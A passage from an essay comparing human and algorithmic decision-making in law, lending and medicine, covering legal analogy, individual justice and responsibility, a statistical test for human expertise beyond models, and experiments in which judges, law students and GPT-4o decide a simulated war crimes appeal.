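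The airline's lawyer replies by distinguishing the cases, that is, by pointing to a relevant difference. Flying this plane, unlike perjury, is not a crime. An airline also has good reason to leave judgements about safety to the pilot. On this view, the copilot is more like the employee who reported the bank. The copilot's lawyer can distinguish that case too, because a bank's breach of regulations rarely causes deaths.

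Sunstein (2021) later put the pattern in general terms. The source case has features x, y and z, and the new case has x, y and perhaps q. Some principle explains why the court decided the source case as it did. If that principle also covers the new case because of the features they share, the court should decide the new case the same way. Finding the principle is the crucial and hardest step.

In the copilot's case, Sunstein considers two principles. The first forbids employers from ever dismissing someone for reasonably judging that a course of action is necessary to save lives. The second always allows them to dismiss someone who refuses a superior's reasonable order, provided the order relates to the job and does not require a crime. The copilot wins under the first and loses under the second, and both are consistent with all six precedents. Further comparison with those precedents therefore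 can't settle the case, and the court has to ask which principle would be better. Letting copilots refuse to take off might make flights safer, or it might lead them to ground planes when safety was hardly in question.

### HYPO and the limits of a fixed list

Sunstein used the example against large claims made for HYPO, Kevin Ashley's program for trade secret disputes. *Reasoning with Legal Cases* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2019) describes how it worked. HYPO represented each case by its legally relevant aspects, which it computed from the facts in a fixed way. It then arranged earlier cases by the aspects they shared with the new dispute. A lawyer could cite earlier cases with the desired outcome, and the other side could answer with counterexamples or point out differences between the cases. A later program, CATO, arranged the relevant factors in a hierarchy to teach law students which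 differences they could use effectively to distinguish cases.

HYPO tended to cite the same cases as real judges and make similar arguments about them. Sunstein nevertheless considered such programs an upscale version of LEXIS, a service for searching legal documents. Such a program might produce every comparison that the two lawyers made above, but it could not judge which principle was better. Sunstein therefore answered "Not yet" when considering whether computers could reason like lawyers.

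He allowed for exceptions. If an employer may not dismiss someone for reporting drug use to the authorities, no plausible principle would allow it to dismiss someone for reporting tax fraud, and a program could resolve a case like that. He also thought that later programs might propose principles and give reasons for preferring one. Ashley could accept most of the criticism, since he said he aimed to describe which arguments from precedent are more persuasive, and he did not think a theory of such arguments had to identify the right answer.

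Atkinson and Bench-Capon point to a limit at an earlier step. These programs began with a list of relevant aspects, but people often use analogies to decide what belongs on the list or whether an item applies. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a California court allowed a mother to claim damages for the distress of seeing a car kill her child, and it made the closeness of their relationship a relevant factor. Suppose that in a later case the witness is the child's kindergarten teacher. Her lawyer might argue that teachers, like mothers, come to love the children they look after. The driver's lawyer might reply that a teacher looks after many children, less intimately. A program can record "close relationship: yes" and compare the two cases only after someone has settled that argument.

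In another US case, police had searched a motor home in a San Diego car park without a warrant. Cars get less protection from searches than houses do. The judges compared the motor home with a car, a house, luggage and a locked car boot. The majority decided it counted as a vehicle because of how its owner was using it at the time, so where a motor home is parked became relevant to later cases.

Legal theorists disagree about whether such reasoning works by analogy. A judge might extract a rule from the old case alone and then apply it to the new one, or might consider both cases together and use the new one to work out what mattered in the old. *AArm Wrestling*, which compares models of both kinds, concludes that the choice between them depends on what one wants from a theory of legal reasoning. In practice, considering both cases together leaves room for a difference that nobody had listed,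 while a rule or similarity metric drawn up beforehand does not.

In 2019 Atkinson and Bench-Capon expected that computers would remain unable to draw such analogies in novel situations, because somebody would first have to write down a comprehensive body of common-sense knowledge. Blass (2023) continued the work on analogy with a program that constructs arguments from historical Illinois cases. Language models have since acquired much of that common-sense knowledge from ordinary text. They can compare teachers with mothers, suggest rival principles and produce arguments for either, and researchers now test them as judges. So some systems, such as a credit model with fixed fields, cannot revise a standard of relevance, but this is not a limit of computers in general. This does not settle whether language models choose good principles, or whether anyone should give their choices legal effect.

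### How much of the skill is deliberation

Lawyers may not reason from principles in the way the copilot example suggests. The legal scholars Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman agree with the sceptics that every analogy depends on some principle. But they draw on psychological research to argue that people usually move straight from one case to another without being aware of the principle that connects them.

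Schauer and Spellman's examples include a famous British case from 1932 about a woman who found a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. An expert in this area of law would quickly connect the snail with a hidden defect in a car, because the buyer can't see inside the bottle or the car's workings. Most other people would see no resemblance. Schauer and Spellman compare the expert to a musician who hears that a note is flat without consulting any theory of sound. They found no evidence that lawyers are better than others at analogies in general. Skill in one field carries over poorly to another, and lawyers see legal similarities because they know the law.

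If this is right, much of what people admire in an experienced official is trained perception, and only a small part is deliberation. The officer may see Ana as "someone who was ill" before reasoning about the case. A model also learns from past cases which patterns go together, and it too may be unable to state the principle. Both can learn the wrong lesson from unrepresentative cases. An official's prejudice may even feel to her like expert insight, since the likeness between cases seems obvious either way.

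Deliberation can still correct that first impression. A lawyer who connects the snail with the car can state the principle that manufacturers are liable for defects buyers can't see, then test it on a clear glass bottle. If the maker should pay even when the buyer could have seen the snail, the principle needs changing. This takes time, and an official with five minutes for each file may never get beyond the first impression.

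An experiment could distinguish deliberation from habit by changing a rule's purpose while keeping the facts the same. Officials could sort applicants for a commercial loan, then sort the same applicants for a hardship fund. If they know why the fund exists and still group people as before, habit probably explains most of their decisions. Researchers could also check whether officials apply their reasons consistently, so that those who excuse one borrower because she was ill apply that reason to the next ill borrower too.

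### Individual justice

Many arguments for human involvement rest on individual justice, the idea of assessing each case on its own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A person, unlike a fixed model, can consider new kinds of information and new kinds of reasons.

The obvious reply is that people generalise too, as the loan officer does when she draws on what she knows of earlier borrowers. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) therefore asks what a right to be "treated as an individual" could sensibly protect.

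One case she discusses is that of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted in the United States of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The court knew only how much he was carrying when he was caught, so it multiplied that amount by eight to estimate the total. After an appeal, prosecutors based a new estimate on seizures from other smugglers at the same airport. Judge Newman rejected this as well, because the figures related "to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

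Jorgensen considers several readings of the right. It can't simply be a right to a decision tailored to the person, because a model with many variables may tailor its results more finely than a judge who uses broad sentencing categories. It might require officials to presume people law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise, but that presumption would no longer protect anyone at sentencing. Jorgensen also doubts that respect requires officials to approach each person as a completely new case.

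On Jorgensen's own reading, the right protects a fair distribution of the law's burdens and benefits. Some people's crimes do not justify extra burdens for others who resemble them. A factor may therefore count against someone only if people can deliberately control it and can know that it counts. If it still imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the benefits to those people must outweigh the burdens. A risk score that counts a defendant's neighbourhood or unstable family fails this test. Dancy (2026) reports in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can still raise an offender's score.

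These conditions rule out many algorithms, but they don't favour decisions just because a human makes them. A judge who is harsher on defendants from poor neighbourhoods also violates them. Jorgensen makes the same complaint about cash bail, no matter how personal the decision that sets it. Bail is typically $10,000, while half of those who stay in jail because they can't pay earn less than about $15,000 a year.

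Jorgensen also discusses the argument that an official should have resilient evidence before harming someone, meaning that new information is unlikely to overturn the conclusion. The bank's estimate for Ana is not resilient, because it falls from 30% to 10% once someone reads her letters. A bank may not need very resilient evidence to refuse a loan, but a court needs it before locking somebody up. The argument supports looking beyond a score for more facts, but leaves open whether a human or an algorithm should weigh them.

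Binns raises two difficulties with adding individual justice to an automated system. One is that individual justice can conflict with other values, such as consistency. Suppose Ana's officer excuses her missed payments while a colleague, after equally careful thought, refuses another borrower with the same history. The second borrower could fairly complain. The bank could require officers to follow each other's decisions, but those decisions would then become a rule, and later borrowers would again be judged by a generalisation.

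The other difficulty is that some people may get more human attention than others. Say the bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month and has enough staff to review 100 of them. The time would go mostly to confident people who know how to complain if it reviews complaints, or to people who are already well off if it reviews the largest loans. A model could pick out unusual applications, but it would miss Ana, because nothing in her file looks unusual. Drawing lots would give everyone the same chance, but reviewers would spend much of their time on files where they have nothing to add.

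### Hearing the person and answering with reasons

Ana may want to talk to somebody even if it makes no difference to the loan. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to obey the law after an official has given them a chance to be heard, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence. A hearing can also change the result, because Ana can correct the facts, or accept them and argue that the usual rule should not apply to her.

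Huq does not think this establishes a right to a human decision. Legislatures can change people's rights drastically without first hearing from each person affected. In criminal trials, where the right to take part is strongest, most defendants speak through a lawyer, so the law may be protecting the choice of a representative more than personal participation. People also find courts hard to understand, sometimes as hard as an algorithm. And no one can claim mercy as a right, since it is by definition at the discretion of whoever grants it.

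A human decision is also not always more dignified than an automated one. A welfare applicant may have to reveal embarrassing facts to a stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes the applicant. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine might be kinder, and that people may later see today's wish for a human listener as an aesthetic preference.

The point about dignity is a good argument against forcing everyone into a hearing, but an agency could let applicants choose. The point about lawyers is less convincing, because a lawyer still presents the client's arguments to someone who can accept them. Ana needs the same from the bank. What she says must be able to change the decision, and the reply must address it, so a sympathetic officer who only reads out the score is not enough.

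A language model could write a reply that addresses every point in Ana's letter without honestly explaining the decision. Jorgensen describes a view on which people are entitled to explanations because they need them to hold the state to account. For that purpose, an explanation must be intelligible and have some connection to how the decision was reached. If the score had already determined the decision, a polished reply would not meet this standard, whether a person or a model wrote it.

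Researchers could test whether reviewers consider applicants' arguments by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except that only one includes a relevant argument, and seeing whether the decisions differ. Asking applicants whether they felt heard would not be enough, because a polite refusal might make them feel heard even if nobody considered their arguments.

### Taking responsibility

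Most of the arguments so far would be weaker if machines made better decisions. Susienka's argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) is meant to hold even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka argues that when a court sends someone to prison for life, a human being should understand what the sentence means for that person, endorse it and bear its moral weight. Otherwise the court denies the defendant what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply as human moral agents. On this view, a court that put every defendant before the same unbiased machine would deny all of them this respect, even though it treated them equally.

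The argument applies most clearly to judges, doctors and others whose roles already give them duties to particular people. A bank employee's duties to Ana are weaker, and a refused loan does less harm. Susienka also worries about the people who hand over such decisions. Having to impose a harsh sentence in person reminds a judge to ask whether the law is just. If citizens and officials delegate too many decisions, they may stop asking whether their laws are just.

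Susienka considers the objection that AI agents might one day take responsibility themselves. She replies that they lack self-consciousness and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible, and that even an AI that had both would not stand in the judge's relationship to the defendant. Another suggestion is to let the system decide but give a person the power to override it. Susienka doubts that this would be enough, because officials under pressure to agree with a system will seldom overrule it. They may become what Karen Yeung, in a report for the Council of Europe, calls "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. By this standard, decision support is acceptable only if the official makes the judgement her own.

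Accuracy statistics can't show whether a person ought to take responsibility for a decision, but investigators can check whether anyone does. They can look at how long an official spent on a case and whether she had the authority to decide otherwise, and they can ask her for her own reasons.

Susienka overstates one point in claiming that probability gives us no information about any individual case. A surgeon who ignored that most similar patients had died after an operation would be failing her patient. The assumption that machines and experts reach the same conclusions also leaves out the hardest choice. Suppose a machine misdiagnoses 5 patients in 100 and doctors misdiagnose 8. Insisting on a doctor's diagnosis then means three more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, and the argument from recognition does not show whether those extra errors are justified. A hospital might avoid part of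 the problem by using the machine's diagnosis and having a doctor take responsibility for the treatment, but the doctor would then be relying on a diagnosis she may be unable to check.

Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that relying on guidance one cannot inspect need not undermine a person's agency. People routinely do this, in what Ferreira calls divisions of deliberative labour. Patients follow medical advice without studying medicine. A court may accept another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning, because it lacks the expertise to judge the matter.

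Ferreira illustrates the idea with a hot stove. One child keeps away from it because she understands that it burns, and another because his parents told him to. Neither gets hurt. Ferreira calls the second child's behavior "mere conformity" because he does the right thing without knowing what justifies it. Mere conformity can be valuable because it lets people benefit from more knowledge than they could acquire themselves. Ferreira assumes that the guidance works and serves a worthwhile end, and holds that an inscrutable process can be judged only by its results.

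This is a reasonable defence of a doctor who relies on a well-tested diagnostic system, but it helps the loan officer less. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its record of results is incomplete. Even a complete record would not show whether it is fair to hold an illness against a borrower. Mere conformity also works badly when circumstances change, as they did for the panel that distrusted gaps in employment before the pandemic. People who know a rule but not the reason for it may keep following it when they should make an exception.

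## A mathematical test of whether people can tell apart cases that look the same to a model

Meehl's contests compared the average accuracy of experts and formulas, which can't show whether the experts also knew something useful that the formulas lacked. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for such knowledge, based on decisions about people with identical records. Suppose two patients arrive in an emergency room with identical records. A doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need treatment. If researchers swap her two decisions, both become wrong. One such pair proves little, because a doctor who tossed a coin to choose between the patients would be right half the time. The researchers collect many pairs, toss a coin for each to decide whether to swap the decisions, and count the errors.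 They repeat the coin tosses and the count many times. If the doctor's real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, she probably knows something that the records leave out.

An expert can pass this test and still predict worse than a model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is the sum of a recorded feature X, an unrecorded feature U and chance. The model uses the exact value of X. The expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, and her forecasts are also noisy. The model can be much more accurate, but only the expert's forecasts contain information about U.

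When records have many fields, hardly any two people match exactly, so the procedure uses pairs that are close by some distance measure. Somebody has to choose that measure, and the same difficulty arises with similarity metrics. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by looking for groups of cases that the available models can't usefully divide, however different the people in them may be.

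### Indistinguishable cases

Let F be the class of models that an organisation could realistically use. A group of cases S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

Y is 1 for a patient who has the outcome and 0 for one who doesn't, and f(X) is the model's forecast from the recorded features. Cov stands for covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if patients with higher forecasts have the outcome more often, and zero if forecast and outcome have no straight-line relation. The tolerance α is a small number. Patients in S may differ in age, sex and blood pressure, but those differences don't help any model in F much to predict which of them will have the outcome.

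The size of such groups depends on F. If F contains a single risk score, everyone with the same score is indistinguishable. If F contains every possible function of the records, people can share a group only if their records imply almost the same risk. A human decision-maker can improve predictions within a group by learning an unrecorded fact, as the loan officer did when she read Ana's letters, or by using the recorded facts in a way that no model in F does.

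The method divides all cases into groups of this kind. When there are only a few models, it can group cases for which every model gives nearly the same forecast. For a larger class, Alur and colleagues use boosting, which starts with a rough forecast and sorts the cases into bands by predicted risk. Within each band, it searches F for a model that would improve the forecast. If it finds one, it revises the forecast and sorts the cases again. It stops when no model in F can improve the forecast much in any band.

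### The theorem

Within each group, researchers use past cases to fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement, Ŷ. For a new patient, they identify the patient's group, ask the expert for her judgement and read the forecast off that group's line. If the expert's judgements in a group have no relation to the outcomes, the line is flat and her judgement does not change the forecast.

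Suppose the models cannot tell apart 100 patients, of whom 40 have the outcome. Without the doctor, the best forecast for each is 0.40, and the average squared error is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The doctor flags 50 of them, and 30 of those have the outcome, compared with 10 of the 50 she doesn't flag. The best forecast is now 0.60 for flagged patients and 0.20 for the others. The average squared error is 0.24 among the flagged and 0.16 among the rest, or 0.20 overall.

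The covariance predicts this gain. The share of patients who were both flagged and had the outcome is 0.30. The share with the outcome times the share flagged is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Four times its square is 0.04, which equals the fall from 0.24 to 0.20.

The theorem generalises the example. For every group and every model f in F,

E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α.

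E is the average over the group, and γ and β are the intercept and slope of the group's line. The procedure therefore beats every model in F by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus an error of 2α.

The proof has two parts. Write m for the group's average outcome. Expanding the square shows that a model's error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = Var(Y) − 2 Cov(f(X), Y) + E[(f(X) − m)²],

where Var(Y), the variance, is the error from forecasting m for everybody. The last term can't be negative and the covariance is at most α, so no model can beat the plain average by more than 2α. The other part concerns the expert. A standard result about fitted lines is that using her judgement reduces the error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance.

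If α is 0.01 in the example, some model might bring the error down to 0.22, but the doctor's 0.20 would still be better. If α is 0.02, the doctor's error is no longer guaranteed to be lower. The value 0.02 is also the threshold in a further result, which covers models that give only yes-or-no forecasts. If some model in F accounted for everything the expert's judgement reveals about the outcome within each group, her covariance could not exceed √(α/2). A covariance of 0.10 exceeds that limit whenever α is below 0.02, which would show that no model in the class can replace what the doctor contributes.

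An expert can contribute even when most of the cases she flags are false alarms. A cautious doctor might flag 90 of the 100 patients, including all 40 with the outcome. She would be right about 50 patients, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 60. But none of the 10 patients she cleared would have the outcome, and no model could have picked them out. Using her judgement would lower the squared error from 0.24 to about 0.22.

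### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Real emergency physicians were cautious in a similar way. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. Physicians deciding whom to admit could consult the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient had fainted. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

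The researchers counted an adverse outcome if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be admitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. They counted admitting a patient as correct if an adverse outcome followed, and sending a patient home as correct if none did.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those with an adverse outcome | Sent home, of those without one |
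|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule is 24 percentage points more accurate than the physicians, but no hospital would want it because it sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome. It scores well only because accuracy weights an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage equally. The guideline rule is a fairer comparison, since it catches almost as many serious cases as the physicians do and admits fewer people who don't need it.

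To test whether the physicians knew something beyond the nine facts, the researchers first sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical entries for those facts. Physicians' decisions tended to correlate with outcomes within these groups, which no function of the nine facts could explain. But most groups had too few patients to show where the physicians helped. Grouping by the score alone gave larger groups, and physicians' decisions were informative at most score values, including those just above and below the usual cut-off. This coarser grouping left open whether a better formula using the same nine facts could have done what the physicians did.

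The main analysis falls between these two and takes F to be all decision trees with up to three successive yes-or-no questions about the nine facts and the score. Boosting on the 2,893 patients produced seven groups that no such tree could usefully divide. In the remaining 724 patients, physicians' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within these groups, most clearly in a group at intermediate risk. In the highest-risk group, the decisions added no information because physicians admitted everyone.

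Across all patients, adding the physicians' decisions reduced the squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 when forecasting each group's average outcome to 0.1362. The 95% intervals around the two figures overlap widely, so Alur and colleagues conclude that physicians did not significantly improve the forecasts on average. They give no interval for the difference, which would have been a more sensitive test because both forecasts concern the same patients. The study gives good evidence that physicians had extra information about some patients, but not that using their decisions for all patients would make forecasts much better.

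The way outcomes are recorded could exaggerate even that information. Admission makes some adverse outcomes more likely to be recorded, because only patients in hospital can have an urgent procedure. Someone who would have had the procedure in hospital but recovers at home counts as having had no adverse outcome, which makes the physician who discharged them look perceptive. The researchers point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure, and that their data showed when discharged patients came back. These facts reduce the problem but do not remove it.

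### Choosing which cases a person should decide

A simple way to divide the work is by group. For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies.

One policy automates only the highest-risk group and admits everybody in it. This covers 7.6% of decisions and changes none of the results, because physicians already admitted all of these patients, but it would protect such patients from a physician's lapse. Another policy automates 86% of decisions and leaves physicians to decide only for the group where they were most informative. It admits 97.4% of the patients who have an adverse outcome and 53.6% of those who don't. Physicians admitted 99.7% and 77.0% of these groups in the test data.

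If 420 of every 1,000 patients have an adverse outcome, the bolder policy avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions and misses about 10 additional serious cases. It therefore doesn't meet guidelines that require automated rules to catch at least 99% of such cases. A hospital would probably get somewhat worse results, because the researchers selected the attractive policies and measured their performance on the same 724 patients.

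In everyday decision support, physicians often choose for themselves when to follow the score. One may ignore it for patients with high blood pressure and another for patients over 65, and the score that works best for the first physician's remaining patients may not be best for the second's. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) prove that one score can be nearly the best available for all such physicians if their habits follow simple rules that the designers can model. If physicians ignore the score in arbitrary ways, there are too many possible patterns to learn from any realistic amount of data.

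Routing cases by information alone can also waste people's time. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that an expert's opinion is worth having only if it could change the decision. They define its value as the average loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing the expert.

The 100 patients from the earlier example show the difference. Without the doctor's judgment, each has an estimated risk of 40%. With it, the 50 patients she flags have a risk of 60% and the other 50 have a risk of 20%. If the hospital admits anyone above 50%, her judgment changes the decision for the 50 flagged patients, and the number of correct decisions rises from 60 to 70. Suppose instead that the hospital considers it five times as important to admit a patient who needs care as to send home one who doesn't. It should then admit anyone whose risk is above one in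 six. All 100 patients are above that threshold whether or not she flags them, so her judgment doesn't change any decisions, even though she knows as much as before.

Shah and colleagues tested this with an X-ray classifier and five radiologists, who each judged 500 images for five conditions. For each radiologist and condition, they checked whether the radiologist's answer had the most decision value on the same images where it most improved the forecast. When both kinds of error mattered equally, the average correlation between the two was 0.48. With a threshold of one in six, it was about zero. With a threshold of five in six, the radiologist's answer had no estimated decision value on any image for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

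The team also compared ways of choosing which tenth of the images a radiologist should review. When both types of error were weighted equally, sending the images where the radiologist's opinion was most likely to improve the decision gave 88 extra correct answers per 1,000 images. Sending those closest to the threshold gave 74. Sending those where the radiologist was expected to add the most information gave 46, slightly more than the 39 from choosing at random.

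These gains are probably larger than most hospitals could expect. Choosing 100 images at random led to a net 39 corrections, so the classifier must have been wrong on at least 39 of them, and a better classifier would leave radiologists less to correct. The lesson for routing holds whatever the size of the gains, but someone must decide beforehand how much weight to give each error. Shah and colleagues assume that the expert's opinion doesn't change these weights. A loan officer who concludes that illness shouldn't count against a borrower may be changing the weights rather than the forecast, and their formula doesn't account for that.

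### Where the added information comes from

A positive result shows that the expert's decisions contain information, but not how she got it. The emergency-room data recorded only whether physicians admitted each patient. A physician might have weighed the reasons for and against, recognised a pattern from experience, or noticed at a glance that the patient looked pale. All three could produce the same covariance. To find out how much deliberation contributed, researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving some physicians more time or asking them for a decision before and after they wrote down their reasons.

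Sometimes the expert has no more facts than the algorithm. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, radiologists and eight leading algorithms judged the same 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 of the patients, or 29.6%, and within this group three radiologists' answers carried information about who had the condition. Since the radiologists had only the image, they must have used it in a way that these algorithms did not, though another algorithm might learn to do the same.

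The radiologists' answers were more useful as evidence than as final decisions. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't. One radiologist cleared 35 patients, of whom 18 were healthy and 17 were not. Accepting that radiologist's answers would make 107 decisions correct, compared with 106 for the algorithms. Used as evidence, a clearance lowers a patient's estimated risk from 72% to 49%, but a hospital that treats anyone whose risk is above one in six would still treat that patient.

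Another problem with this study is that nobody knew for certain which lungs had collapsed, so the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the true outcome. A radiologist may agree with that vote partly because radiologists learn the same conventions, including any mistaken ones. Shah and colleagues have the same problem because they used the votes of each radiologist's four colleagues.

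The method requires an outcome that people accept as the right one to predict. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise the related objection that researchers can measure complementarity only once they know the true answers, and that it covers only relative accuracy. A person and a model who predict badly together can still achieve it if their joint predictions are slightly better than those either makes alone.

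People can disagree about which outcome a decision should serve. A bank that sets Y to repayment can test whether its officers predict repayment. But if an officer approves Ana because she thinks it unfair to hold an illness against anyone, decisions like hers might show no covariance with repayment, or a harmful one, and the bank would not learn whether she was right. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out aims such as fairness and assumes that the relation between records and outcomes stays the same. They suggest that a decision-maker could use a preference for fairness to distinguish cases that are indistinguishable for predicting the main outcome. That would be a reason for a person to intervene, but the covariance could not confirm it.

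### When notes and images become inputs

The bleeding study compared physicians with models that received nine facts and a score. A hospital could now give a model the physician's notes, laboratory results and scans as well. The same definition of indistinguishable cases would apply, but X would contain much more information, and the groups in which a physician could still improve on the model might be smaller.

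Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much one source of information adds to another. They take the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from one agent's decisions plus a new source, and subtract the best average payoff from those decisions alone. In the example with 100 patients, if each correct decision earns one point, the doctor adds 10 points in total to what the models provide, because the ideal decision-maker gets 70 patients right with her and 60 without her.

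One application of the test used chest X-rays, with blood tests for heart problems as the outcome so that radiologists did not decide who was right. Five image models each added information to the radiologists' written reports, and the reports added information to every model, so giving the image to a model did not make the report redundant. The calculation shows only what an ideal user could gain. When people tried to spot faked videos, an algorithm's forecasts contained about 65% of the available information value, but the decisions of people who saw those forecasts contained only about 30%.

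A language model can extract some of what the reports contain. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained one to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and list the findings that the recommendation had missed. They first used a language model to identify possible findings across many reports and mark which reports contained each one. They then estimated how much each finding improved the best possible decision once the recommendation was known. Training rewarded the model for listing findings that helped and gave no reward for findings that were not in the text.

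In a controlled test, the researchers hid two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, from the recommendation and checked whether the model would report them for the right patients. It scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for the same model without the training. With real radiology reports, its findings significantly improved on an image model's forecasts of heart problems. A cardiologist and an internist who reviewed several cases mostly agreed with the findings, though one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart trouble. The method also discards findings that are too rare for reliable estimates, which is a serious omission here because a broken leg is by definition rare.

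*Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) also found that adding physicians' notes to a hospital model improved how well it ranked patients by risk. A standard measure of that ranking rose by about 2.3% for predicting death and 3.0% for predicting readmission. The notes helped more with readmission because they described behaviour and circumstances at discharge that coded records tend to leave out.

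The model still depends on the physician, who wrote the notes it uses. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) extends this point to records that don't look like opinions. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders a test, asks for a consultation or has the patient monitored more closely. Data on these actions improve the model's forecasts, but the improvement may only reflect what the doctor already suspected. If the hospital relied on the model to identify such patients before anyone had examined them, some of the information behind its forecasts would be missing.

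Whether the human advantage shrinks therefore depends on who produces the new inputs. A scanner can send an image straight to a model, and Ana could upload her hospital letters without a loan officer's help. In both cases information moves from U to X, and the human decision-maker may no longer be needed to supply it. A note that a patient seemed confused is different, because somebody had to examine the patient first. Researchers could repeat the test with such notes among the recorded features and find that the physician's final decision adds no further information. The hospital could then automate the decision, but someone would still have to examine the patient.

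## Experiments on how people and models match new cases to old ones

The emergency-room data suggest that physicians knew something beyond the records, but they don't show how physicians compared a new patient with earlier ones. Experimenters can study that comparison more directly by changing one detail of a case and checking whether decisions change. If changing a detail that should be irrelevant affects decisions, people are not judging relevance by the standard they are supposed to use.

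### Students and convenient precedents

*Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2007) tested whether people's political views affect which earlier cases they consider similar to a new one. The participants were undergraduates in the first experiment and both undergraduates and law students in the second. Each read a mock newspaper article describing a discrimination dispute and an earlier case that served as a precedent. Participants were more likely to find the earlier case analogous when its outcome supported the policy they favoured in the new dispute. Legal training did not appear to weaken this tendency.

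The researchers expected the bias to be clearest when two cases were moderately similar. Suppose a private club refuses to admit women, and its lawyer cites a ruling that let a religious school reject a teacher. A reader who wants the club to win can point out that both are private organisations, while one who wants it to lose can reply that only the school had a religious reason. If the precedent had concerned another private club that refused women, the second reader would have found it much harder to deny the similarity.

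Some of this may be reasonable, since people who think an earlier ruling was wrong have a reason to reject it as a precedent. But their disagreement with the ruling doesn't make the facts of the two cases less alike.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Flexible Legal Similarity* interpreted the experiments as suggesting that real judges also see as much similarity between cases as they need to get the outcome they want. Later research found that judges and students can respond to the same case in opposite ways, which is a reason to be careful about this inference.

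### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Each judge saw only one of four versions. The defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, in legally irrelevant ways, and a weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it.

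The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the precedent. The difference between the defendants is harder to attribute to chance because it is so large.

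The judges also gave written reasons, which discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never the defendant's characteristics. Anyone who read only these opinions would have thought the judges were comparing the case with earlier law. Asking officials for their reasons is therefore an unreliable way to find out which similarities affected their decisions, and the judges may not have known themselves.

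*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same case. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy for the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Rapoport, in a column written with a federal judge, the model received the same packet as the judges: the facts, the briefs and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a "formalist" judge, one that applies legal rules and ignores everything else.

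Posner later suggested a reason for this in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes. He said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind them. The judges in the experiment left sympathy out of their written reasons. If real opinions also leave it out, a model that learns from them will have little chance to learn how sympathy affects decisions. GPT-4o may therefore have reproduced how judges justify their decisions more closely than how they make them.

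### A car accident under two legal tests

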